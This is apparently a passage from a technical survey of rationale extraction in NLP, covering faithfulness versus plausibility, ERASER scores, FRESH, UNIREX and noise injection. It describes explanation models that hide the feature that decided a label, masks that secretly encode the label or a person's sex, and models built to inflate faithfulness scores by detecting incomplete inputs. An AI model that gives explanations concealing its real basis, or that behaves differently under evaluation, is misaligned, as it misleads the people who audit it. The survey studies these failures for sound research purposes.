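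Yu and colleagues' complement predictor fails on the same dataset. When Merlin's selection removes the only fish or the only fruit from a picture, nothing remains, so the complement predictor can't tell the classes apart. It doesn't detect the problem in 12 of the 14 pictures, even though each selected object is uninformative.

κ is hard to calculate for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove only that it is no larger than the number of possible selections in one input. For a single word from a 145-word review, this limit is 145, which is far too high for a useful guarantee, and it is far higher still if any set of words can be selected. They therefore assume that κ is small in practice and conjecture that a harmful set of features would be hard for an extractor to find even where one exists. The theorem also requires two classes and a label that the input fully determines, but two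 people can describe a beer in the same words and rate it differently.

This result still improves on the class-wise theorem because it gives a numerical bound and does not require independent words or optimal players. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the calculated bound always stayed below the measured value of Q, as it should if κ and α are moderate. It was close to the measured value for large selections but much too low for the small ones that rationale extraction needs.

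Wäldchen and colleagues also tested the adversary on census data. They trained a classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to reveal one attribute per person, and penalized it for revealing sex. Without an adversary, Merlin switched to a code, revealing education for men and working hours for women. The classifier still discriminated by sex, but the revealed attributes looked harmless. With an adversary and a high soundness requirement, Merlin went back to revealing sex despite the penalty. A higher penalty made Merlin hide sex, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about the level of guessing.

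For this experiment, the researchers removed marital status and relationship (such as husband or wife) from the data. When they left these attributes in, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex. The adversary can't prevent that, because the attributes correlate with sex in the data itself.

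## In what sense is the snippet a faithful explanation?

The snippet is faithful in the narrow sense that it is the only part of the text the predictor receives. It doesn't show why the extractor chose those words or how the predictor got from them to the label. The extractor's choice can also depend on words outside the snippet.

Jain and colleagues call the narrow property faithfulness by construction. However complex the predictor is, it can use only the words it receives, so a user can be certain that no other words contributed to its output. *Breaking Free from MMI* calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion".

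Whether that guarantee holds depends on what stays fixed. With g for the extractor and f for the predictor, the whole system computes

ŷ = f(x, z), with z = g(x)

where f reads only the words of x that the mask z selects. If someone changes an unselected word and keeps the mask, the prediction can't change. But if they run the whole system again, the extractor reads the new word and may produce a different mask, which can change the prediction. Unselected words therefore have no direct effect, but they can have an indirect one.

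For example, an extractor might select the ruby phrase only when the rest of the review is favorable, and otherwise select a complaint about the foam. Someone who sees only the ruby phrase can't tell that the comments on taste and aroma had any influence.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method, FRESH, can't readily explain why it selected a particular snippet, and that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses it. FRESH also doesn't narrow the snippet down. Their movie reviews average 728 words, so a 30% snippet has about 218 words, any of which may have determined the label.

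### When the deciding word stays hidden

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate the indirect effect with an invented movie review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." They suppose that the model associates "Iran" with negative reviews and that its extractor was trained on words people marked as reasons. People avoid marking a country's name as a reason, so the extractor infers a negative label from "Iran" but selects "disappointed" as the rationale. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction, although neither word is in the rationale.

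This works even if "disappointed" alone is a weak signal. Suppose 90% of reviews that mention Iran are negative, and the rate is the same for those that also contain "disappointed". Among all reviews with "disappointed", only 60% are negative, because people also write "not disappointed". If the extractor selects this word only from reviews that mention Iran, 90% of the "disappointed" snippets that the predictor receives are negative. A developer who saw the snippet would think the model put too much weight on an ordinary word, and would leave the association with Iran in place.

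In this example, the human marks create an incentive for the extractor to hide the word. With labels alone, it could select "Iran". But other training goals can have the same effect, as the penalty for revealing a person's sex did in the census experiment by Wäldchen and colleagues.

To test how much information the mask itself carries, Jacovi and Goldberg also trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from the mask's zeros and ones, without the words. The table shows the network's accuracy. Dashes mark cases where training did not converge.

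| Task | Chance | 2016 method | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two classes | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| AGNews | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| IMDB movie reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |

The mask often contains information about the model's decision, though usually less with FRESH, which trains its predictor separately. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the information. For example, sports reports and business reports may have their most telling words in different places. The mask also shows the length of the text, because it has one digit per word. And if a model chooses one label more often than the others, a network can predict the model's decisions better than chance by always guessing that label.

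### A classifier inside the extractor

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build a rationale model that looks reasonable and explains very little:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Build an extractor that runs this classifier. If the result is positive, it selects the three most positive words in the text, and otherwise the three most negative.
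3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's decision from these three words.
4. Train a single network to imitate the extractor from step 2, so that the hidden classifier no longer exists as a separate part.

The final model has the same two-part architecture as the 2016 method, and its predictor may rely on the meaning of the selected words. But in a mixed review, the hidden decision determines whether the reader sees praise or criticism, and the snippet doesn't show what led to that decision.

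Zheng and colleagues conclude that a snippet explains a prediction only if people understand how the extractor chose it. They compare the snippet to the vector that the last layer of an image classifier receives. Each is the only input to the final step of a prediction, but hardly anyone would call the vector an explanation.

The comparison leaves out the advantage that people can read words. A user can object that "disappointed that it's so short" is a poor reason to call a review negative, but can't object to a list of numbers in the same way. The snippet lets people check whether it supports the label, but not how the model chose it.

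To see how well people understand the selection, Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in SST sentences with near-synonyms, such as "strong" with "solid". Graduate students checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged. In all 91, they also thought the old rationale still supported the prediction. The next table covers only replacements that didn't change the model's prediction.

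| Measure | 2016 method | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, five classes | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| Selection rate | 23.1% | 24.9% |
| Replacements that changed the selection | 22.6% | 33.5% |
| Selection changes at the replaced word itself | 78.3% | 29.6% |

In a second test, participants studied ten examples and then had to recognize the model's real selections before and after a replacement. They got 45 of 80 answers right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

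The result for the 2016 method is a fairly minor concern, because most changes in selection affected only the replaced word, and an extractor may well score "strong" and "solid" differently. The changes in HardKuma's selections are harder to explain, because most affected other words in the sentence. Some of these changes may be small, since the study counted any word with a value above zero as selected.

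Neither result shows that the predictor used anything other than the selected words. A sentence can contain several adequate rationales, and an extractor that switches between them can be unpredictable while still accurately showing the predictor's input. The study also left out cases where replacing an unselected word changes the prediction, which are the most informative ones for the Iran problem.

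### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute these problems to a mismatch between what the model does and how people interpret it. Readers may take a snippet as a summary made before the label was chosen, or as evidence for a label already chosen. The snippet may not be a neutral summary, because the extractor may have inferred the label before selecting the text. It also isn't evidence for an earlier decision, because the model's official decision comes after the selection.

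A neutral summary would require an extractor that has no access to the classification task, and Jacovi and Goldberg say that no current model has such an extractor. FRESH's extractor has access to the task through its word scores, which come from a classifier trained on the same labels.

They propose a different order, which they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
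2. The extractor selects words as evidence for that label.
3. The program runs the predictor on the selected words and checks that it gives the same label.

The extractor can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy stays the same as with the full text, which is a practical advantage. By their calculation, restricting the predictor to a rationale raised the error on movie reviews by 160% with the 2016 method and by 20% with FRESH.

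One example is a news report about a flaw in Siemens phones, which a classifier filed under science and technology instead of business. The classifier gave the right answer when it received only the body of the report. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline made it wrong again. The user learns which words can change the decision, and can check this by running the classifier.

But this method cannot give that guarantee, because the predictor takes the full text as input. The check shows only that the snippet is enough to predict the label. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a model that classifies a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive, with the single word "nice" as the rationale. Almost any sentiment classifier would label "nice" positive, so the word would pass the check whatever the model based its decision on.

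Zheng and colleagues object that the check uses texts with missing words, on which a classifier may behave arbitrarily. Jacovi and Goldberg partly avoid this by including randomly masked texts in training. Zheng and colleagues would rather keep selecting the snippet before the prediction and make the extractor understandable, but they don't propose such an extractor.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

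In an earlier opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers will always find counterexamples of this kind, because an explanation simplifies what the model does, so it loses information and will be misleading for some inputs. They therefore ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for its purpose. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it.

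Existing tests, they found, rely on three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some words matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

Tests of whether a rationale is faithful rely on assumptions that can fail. A model with faithful rationales and one with a hidden classifier could make the same predictions, so comparing predictions cannot distinguish them. The synonym test assumes that similar sentences should have similar rationales, but a sentence may contain several good ones. Tests that delete words usually assume that each word contributes independently to the prediction, which is false whenever two phrases have the same meaning.

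Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgment as a test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

For rationale models, one graded measure of faithfulness could be the share of texts in which replacing an unselected word changes the prediction. This would directly measure how much the unselected words influence the prediction.

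### The ERASER scores

The usual measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales. Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label when it reads the full text x. Let m(r) be the probability of the same label from the rationale alone, and m(x∖r) the probability from the text without the rationale. The two scores are

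sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the positive label for a full beer review, 0.90 for the snippet alone, and 0.60 for the remaining text. Sufficiency is then 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score.

The ERASER scores follow the conditions in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, but they use the output of one classifier in place of the true label. A rationale can therefore score well even when the classifier is wrong.

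DeYoung and colleagues tested several ways of ranking words by importance for the same movie review classifier. The table gives averages over snippets ranging from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

| Ranking | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.097 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.112 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.058 |

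All three methods do much better than random ranking, but removing the words that LIME ranks highest lowers the probability by only 0.187 on average. This could mean that LIME misses important words, or that the reviews contain redundant evidence. If a review has two equally convincing phrases, deleting either one may hardly change the prediction, so each would then have a comprehensiveness score near zero even if the classifier uses both.

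DeYoung and colleagues considered models that select a snippet first to be inherently faithful, so they did not compute these scores for them. They reported only the accuracy of the predictions and how much the rationales overlapped with the text humans had marked. On the fact-checking task, the 2016 method trained on labels alone predicted the label with an F1 of 0.718, but its rationales had no overlap with the marked text. The extractor must have selected either the wrong words or none, yet the result would still count as faithful by the benchmark's standard.

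Computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores would not have helped much. The system's prediction for the full text, m(x), is the predictor's output for the snippet, m(r), so the two are always equal. Every snippet therefore gets a sufficiency score of 0, which is the score of a perfectly sufficient rationale, even if the snippet is just a full stop that encodes the label. Comprehensiveness requires running the predictor on the text with the snippet removed, a kind of input it was not trained on.

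### Texts with missing words

Deletion tests have a similar problem with ordinary classifiers, which learn from complete texts. When the probability drops after a deletion, the cause may be the lost evidence or just that the input no longer resembles the training texts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument incomplete, because for a given trained model the deletion did cause the drop. They object instead that the size of the drop depends on things an explanation shouldn't reflect, such as the random seed.

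They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. The test measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker that never appeared in training. Suppose the classifier gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If its output for the blank marker is 0.90, the word's importance is the difference, 0.05. With another random seed, the output for the marker might be 0.20 and the importance would be 0.75, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "excellent".

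Their remedy is to also train the classifier on incomplete texts. Each training text gets a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

It also changed the ERASER scores. The next table uses rationales from random search, which tries many random snippets and keeps the one with the best score. The scores are multiplied by 100. In the sentence-pair task, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.

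| Task | Score | Ordinary training | With incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Sufficiency | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Sentence pairs | Comprehensiveness | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | Sufficiency | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | Comprehensiveness | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Fact checking | Sufficiency | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Fact checking | Comprehensiveness | 32.5 | 18.8 |

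Comprehensiveness got worse on all three tasks. Hase and colleagues explain that incomplete texts easily push an ordinary classifier to extreme probabilities, which makes high scores easier to find. Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. So a method can get a good score by trying enough snippets, without any insight into how the classifier works.

Developers can also inflate the scores on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* adds a component that detects whether a text is complete, so that the model can behave differently when words are missing. On Evidence Inference, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention-based rationales and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words, while the F1 score of the predictions stayed at 58.2. These scores are therefore weak evidence when a model's developer stands to gain from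 them.

Rationale models have an advantage here because their predictors are trained on snippets, so snippets are familiar input. Training on random masks, as Jethani and colleagues do, should make the complement more familiar too. But their EVAL-X test uses a separate predictor, and Hase and colleagues point out that the test's results may not reflect the model that does the task. EVAL-X can show that a snippet contains evidence for the label, but not that the original predictor used it.

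### Faithful to which classifier?

An ERASER score applies only to the classifier m in the formula. Suppose a company uses a full-text classifier and trains a rationale model on the same labels to explain it. The two may give a review the same label even though the rationale model relies on the ruby phrase and the full-text classifier relies on the overall verdict. The snippet's sufficiency could then be 0 for the rationale model and 0.50 for the full-text classifier. The company has to run the test on the full-text classifier to learn anything about it.

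The same separation exists in FRESH, where Jain and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the final predictor, not for the support model that scored the words.

*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the purpose of rationale extraction as explaining the connection between a text and its label, independently of any particular model. This is a reasonable goal, but it differs from explaining why a given classifier made a decision. The paper's norm criterion doesn't provide that explanation, because a strong response to a snippet doesn't establish that the response determined the label. The reported gains are in overlap with human marks, which measures plausibility.

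Namazov and colleagues (2026) ran their tests on the classifier they wanted to explain, which was for human rights cases. Their legal expert had a poor opinion of the snippets, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard this doesn't show that the snippets were unfaithful, because the classifier may have relied on them.

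## What does it cost to make the snippets readable?

Selecting whole phrases instead of scattered words usually lowers accuracy only slightly, but it makes the snippet a less exact explanation. A phrase that reads well can include words that had no effect on the prediction and leave out distant words that would have mattered. Readers may not notice this, since they find unbroken text easy to read even when a program picked it at random.

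### Three telling words, far apart

Suppose a 145-word review describes the beer's look in only one sentence, somewhere in the middle:

"It poured cloudy from the bottle my brother brought back from Belgium, looked flat by the time we had found clean glasses, and stayed dull even under the bright kitchen lamp."

The evidence is the words "cloudy", "flat" and "dull", with ten other words between each and the next. Suppose the true rating is 0.2, and the predictor outputs 0.2 if it receives all three words, 0.3 for two, 0.4 for one and 0.6 for none, whatever other words it receives. For each of three selections, the table shows the squared error plus the 2016 penalty of λ₁ per word and λ₂ per switch.

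| Selection | λ₁ = 0.0004, λ₂ = 0.0008 | λ₁ = 0.0004, λ₂ = 0.004 | λ₁ = 0.004, λ₂ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cloudy", "flat" and "dull" | **0.0060** | 0.0252 | 0.252 |
| Everything from "cloudy" to "dull" | 0.0108 | **0.0172** | 0.172 |
| "cloudy" | 0.0420 | 0.0484 | **0.124** |

The first column uses the weights from the 2016 beer experiments, which give the three separate words the lowest cost. The prediction is exact and the snippet contains nothing superfluous. But someone who reads only "cloudy flat dull" can't tell whether the last two words describe the look or the taste.

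In the second column, the penalty for switches is five times as high. Filling a gap of ten words adds 10λ₁ to the penalty and removes 2λ₂, so it lowers the total once λ₂ is more than five times λ₁. The extractor therefore selects all 23 words from "cloudy" to "dull". The prediction stays the same and the text is fluent, but the snippet is less faithful, because 20 of its words are irrelevant and readers can't tell that the brother and Belgium had no influence.

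In the third column, both penalties are ten times higher again, and the extractor selects only "cloudy". The predictor now outputs 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the shorter snippet is easier to read but makes the prediction less accurate. A hard limit of one short phrase would have the same effect, because no short phrase contains more than one of the three words.

The effect of leaving words out depends on which classifier the snippet is meant to explain. In the 2016 design, the predictor never receives "flat" and "dull", so omitting them harms only the prediction. If the snippet is meant to explain a classifier that receives the whole review, omitting them hides two of the three words that determined the rating. The irrelevant words are a problem in both cases, even though the 23-word snippet is faithful by construction.

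A program could also give the reader context by highlighting the three words within the full sentence, but the reader might then judge the label from text that the predictor never received.

Lei and colleagues didn't test how people read their snippets. They simply assumed that a short selection is interpretable.

### How much accuracy do unbroken snippets lose?

Jain and colleagues measured this by having each method select either one unbroken span or the same number of words from anywhere in the text. The table gives macro F1 for the 2016 method and for two versions of FRESH, which trains its predictor on snippets cut out beforehand. The two versions differ in how they score the words.

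| Task | Attention, unbroken | Attention, scattered | Gradient, unbroken | Gradient, scattered | 2016 method, unbroken | 2016 method, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| AGNews | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Movie reviews | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
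| Reading questions | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The difference between scattered words and unbroken spans is small, and which does better varies by task. Averaged over the five tasks, scattered words are ahead by 0.4 points with attention scores and by 1.6 points with the 2016 method, while unbroken spans are ahead by 1.6 points with gradient scores. Most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between random seeds.

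The same kind of snippet does better with all three methods on only two tasks. Scattered words do better on AGNews, where the texts average 30 words and a 20% snippet has about six. Six content words from different parts of a report probably indicate its topic better than six consecutive words, some of which will be "the" or "of". Unbroken spans do better on Evidence Inference, where the answer often depends on how words combine. For example, "reduced" and "pain" mean little without the "not" before them and the treatment they refer to.

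Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, found that a continuity penalty can improve a model's score. Their model, LimitedInk, reached an F1 of 0.90 on movie reviews with the penalty and 0.81 without it. Removing the term that controls length also lowered the score, to 0.79. Each removal may have made the model harder to train, so the result doesn't show that unbroken text is more informative.

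### What people make of the snippets

Jain and colleagues also asked people to predict the labels from the snippets. They took 100 random test texts from each of two tasks, movie reviews and multi-sentence reading questions, and showed each snippet to three crowd workers. The workers guessed whether a movie review was positive or negative, or judged whether a proposed answer to a reading question was true. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and how easy the text was to read and understand from 1 to 5.

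The snippets came from human annotators, random selection, the 2016 method and FRESH. The researchers took the majority answer for each text and averaged the ratings.

| Snippet | Movies, correct | Movies, confidence | Movies, readability | Questions, correct | Questions, confidence | Questions, readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.44 | 3.82 | 87% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
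| Random, unbroken | 84% | 3.18 | 3.80 | 65% | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.09 | 2.07 | 58% | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| 2016 method, unbroken | 88% | 3.39 | 4.17 | 57% | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| 2016 method, scattered | 84% | 2.97 | 2.90 | 66% | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, unbroken | 92% | 3.31 | 3.88 | 69% | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 87% | 3.23 | 3.63 | 65% | 2.60 | 2.50 |

Unbroken snippets got higher readability ratings in all six comparisons, by more than a point in five of them. In the sixth, FRESH on movie reviews, the difference was 0.25. FRESH's highest-scoring words may often be next to each other, so even the "scattered" version contains whole phrases.

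On movie reviews, workers rated random unbroken passages almost as readable as the text that people had marked, 3.80 against 3.82. The 2016 method scored higher than both. These ratings make sense if the workers were judging whether the text was continuous, since human annotators tend to mark several separate phrases in a review, while the unbroken snippets are single passages. Yet the human-marked phrases were the most useful, with 99% correct answers.

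The same split is sharper in the reading questions. Workers found the 2016 method's unbroken snippets slightly more readable than random ones and were slightly more confident about them, but they answered only 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for random snippets. With 100 texts, that gap could be due to chance, so the method may not be worse than random selection. But it clearly wasn't much better, which the readability ratings didn't reflect.

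Readability is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. The program that picked the random passages had no access to any classifier, so their high ratings can't reflect what a classifier based its decision on. Readers' correct answers aren't evidence either, because people apply their own understanding of the text. Readers classified 84% of the movie reviews correctly from random passages, which were long enough to include some of the reviewer's opinion.

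Jain and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can occur together but don't have to. Two more recent papers agree. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) says that text experts marked as evidence for a cancer diagnosis is highly plausible but may still be unfaithful to the model, and it tests the text's sufficiency separately. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) states that "plausibility is not source tracking" and cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

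### Do the shortest snippets help people most?

A snippet can also be hard to use because it is too short. Shen and colleagues tested this with LimitedInk, which they trained separately for five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text. They extracted a snippet of each length from each of 100 movie reviews that the model had classified correctly. For comparison, they made random snippets with the same number of words and about the same number of separate pieces.

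Crowd workers guessed the sentiment from the snippet and rated their confidence. Dots of random length replaced the hidden words so that the workers couldn't tell how long the review was. The researchers divided 200 workers into ten groups so that no worker saw the same review twice, because someone who judged several snippets from one review would gradually have read most of it. Of the 200 workers, 110 took part and completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

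When the snippets were 10% of the review's length, the workers were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's snippets and 63% of the time with random ones. Longer snippets helped more, based on the F1 scores for negative reviews.

| Length | LimitedInk | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The advantage over random text grows to about 10 points when rationales contain 40% of the text, then stops growing. Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest rationales are not the best for people and that about 40% may be a good compromise. Earlier studies on these reviews mostly extracted 10% to 30%.

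Selecting the top 10% gave readers no measurable benefit in the study, but the evidence doesn't show that the shortest snippets are worse than random ones. Each combination of length and method has slightly under 600 judgments, too few for a difference of two percentage points to be meaningful. The statistically significant difference the researchers report concerns which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

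It is less clear that length was the problem. A 10% snippet of these long reviews has about 73 words, and one clear sentence is often enough to convey an opinion of a film. The selection may have been poor, or the pieces too small. In the earlier study, people got 84% right with random unbroken passages and 65% with the same amount of scattered text, so breaking up a snippet can greatly reduce accuracy. Shen and colleagues used the same number of pieces for LimitedInk and the random snippets, but they didn't vary that number separately from the length.

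A short selection can mislead. In one example, with 20% of the text selected, the model based a correct positive prediction on "life-affirming". There was a "not" before the word, so it didn't express the reviewer's own opinion. A snippet with more context would have shown this.

The study covers one dataset and one extraction method. It also left out reviews that the model had misclassified, so it can't show which length best helps people notice errors.

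Human studies from 2026, such as the one with a legal expert by Namazov and colleagues, are smaller. In *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026), people classified posts about disasters from extracted text or image regions alone, and then from both together. Each of the two sets has ten text snippets and ten image snippets. This design can test whether an image makes up for uninformative text, but it has too few examples to settle how long a snippet should be.

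### Training on the phrases people mark

If people prefer phrases like those they would mark themselves, the extractor could be trained on phrases people have marked. Jain and colleagues tried this with marked phrases for 20%, 50% or all of the training texts. On Evidence Inference, this improved the 2016 method's predictions considerably and FRESH's slightly. On reading questions, it helped neither method.

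Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, trained for plausibility and faithfulness together. In their design, the classifier reads the full text and the extractor scores the words, so a snippet doesn't limit what the classifier can use. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_task + α_f · L_faith + α_p · L_plaus

The first is the usual prediction loss. The last is the cross-entropy between the extractor's word scores and the human marks. The middle one is based on the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. For comprehensiveness, it is

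L_comp = max(−m, L(x) − L(x∖r)) + m

where L(x) is the classifier's loss on the full text and L(x∖r) its loss after the program removes the snippet. Suppose the margin m is 1 and the loss on the full text is 0.1. If removing the snippet raises the loss to 0.3, L_comp is 0.8. It reaches zero once the loss without the snippet is at least 1.1. This trains the classifier to do badly without the selected words.

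Gradients can't pass through the discrete step of selecting the highest-scoring words, so a separate extractor is trained only on the human marks, while the faithfulness terms change the classifier. The method therefore makes human-like snippets more faithful by making the classifier depend on them. Chan and colleagues also tested a version in which the two networks share most of their layers, so that all three terms affect the extractor too.

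The next table gives results on SST. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency scores are better. The first row uses integrated gradients, which scores words using an ordinary classifier's gradients.

| Training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, gradient-based scores | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Human marks only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% |
| Human marks and faithfulness, separate networks | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
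| Human marks and faithfulness, shared layers | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |

Training on human marks alone produced the most plausible snippets across five datasets, but also the worst faithfulness scores of the methods that used marks. Adding the faithfulness terms more than doubled comprehensiveness on SST and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The snippets still matched the human marks well. The two combined versions reached 85.8 and 82.6 on a measure of how consistently the scores rank marked words above unmarked ones, where 100 is perfect, compared with 49.9 for the gradient-based scores.

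Both combined versions still scored around 75 on this measure when people had marked only 0.5% of the training sentences, or about 35. SST sentences are short and express opinions in fairly obvious words, so harder tasks may require more marked sentences.

Some of the trade-off remained. A larger output network for the extractor raised the match with human marks from 82.6 to 84.5 but worsened sufficiency from 0.113 to 0.154. Chan and colleagues see this as a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness. But comprehensiveness shows no clear trend across the three sizes they tried, so the evidence for a trade-off comes only from sufficiency.

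Another test raises doubts about what the faithfulness scores mean after this kind of training. The researchers replaced the extractor with fixed selections of words and trained the classifier to depend on those. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 with the words people had marked, 0.242 with the words they had not marked, and 0.171 with random words. Even the score for random words was higher than the ordinary classifier's score in the table. Accuracy was between 93.5% and 94.1% in all three cases.

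So training can raise comprehensiveness for words that are poor evidence. The classifier may have come to rely on those words, in which case the snippets faithfully reflect its odd reasoning. It may also have learned to recognize incomplete texts and make less confident predictions on them. The marked words did score better on sufficiency, at 0.249 compared with 0.357 for the unmarked ones (lower is better), so the marks had some relevance.

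### When a human-like snippet hides a wrong answer

Chan and colleagues also ran a user study with 50 SST sentences and five annotators. The annotators saw each sentence with the rationale highlighted and guessed which label the model had predicted. They then saw the prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it.

| Highlights | Correct guesses | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – |
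| Human marks | 81.2% | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate networks | 83.6% | 3.96 |
| A2R trained on human marks | 41.2% | 2.97 |

The first two rows use the true label as the right answer because no model made a prediction there. UNIREX did about as well as the human highlights. A2R, which has a helper that reads the whole text, did worse than guessing, although its highlights closely matched the human ones.

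The reason is that A2R often predicted the wrong label. For example, it classified a sentence calling a film "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" as positive. All five annotators read the sentence as negative and gave A2R's highlights the lowest possible rating for fit.

A2R's snippets are faithful by construction and plausible by the usual measure, overlap with human marks, but annotators couldn't work out the model's prediction from them. They were still slightly more confident in their guesses with A2R's snippets than with UNIREX's. These results are a strong argument against using overlap as the only test, especially for models that make many errors.

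The study is small, and agreement between annotators was low, with a kappa of 0.25 for the guesses and 0.16 for the ratings of fit. The annotators also guessed the true label less often when human marks were highlighted than when nothing was, so highlights may distract people from a short sentence that they can easily judge as a whole.

Researchers are still trying to combine both properties. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) pursues this goal for classifiers that are already trained.

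### Adding noise to the snippet

In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) tried to make snippets more plausible without human marks. During training, their program replaces some of the snippet's less important words with random ones before passing the snippet to the predictor. If the extractor selects a full stop as a code for a positive review, the noise often replaces the full stop and breaks the code. Words that carry real evidence usually survive, so the extractor does better by selecting them.

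The program judges importance by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. The probability of replacing a word w is

(w_max − TF-IDF(w)) / Σ (w_max − TF-IDF(w′)) · p · n

where w_max is the highest score in the text, n is the number of words, the sum runs over all of them, and p sets the amount of noise. Take the five-word text "the film is cast perfectly", with made-up scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. With p = 0.2, the probabilities are about 35% for "the" and "is", 27% for "film", 4% for "cast" and zero for "perfectly". If the extractor selected the whole text, the program would replace one word on average.

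Storek and colleagues added this noise to a version of A2R based on BERT. BeerAdvocate had asked for the beer reviews to be withdrawn, so the researchers built a new benchmark, with 40,000 IMDB reviews for training and the older movie reviews with human marks for testing. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Task | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise | Overlap with marks, no noise | Overlap with marks, noise |
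|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 84.0% | 85.7% | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| Movie reviews, new benchmark | 82.4% | 87.9% | 27.6 | 33.3 |
| Reading questions | 66.1% | 66.4% | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| Fact checking | 82.1% | 78.2% | 36.7 | 39.5 |

The overlap improved on all four tasks, though the gain on the older movie benchmark could be due to chance. Accuracy improved or stayed about the same on three tasks and fell by almost four points on fact checking. More plausible snippets therefore don't always reduce accuracy, and the noise sometimes improves both plausibility and accuracy.

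Storek and colleagues say that their method maintains or improves faithfulness. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.02 to 0.05 on the older movie benchmark and from 0.03 to 0.04 on the new one, and stayed at 0.02 on fact checking. But these scores are very low. Even at 0.05, removing a fifth of the review lowered the probability of the predicted label by only five percentage points. DeYoung and colleagues got about the same drop by deleting randomly ranked words, although they used a different classifier and a range of lengths. The noise did not measurably reduce faithfulness, but the scores were already so low that they had little room to fall.

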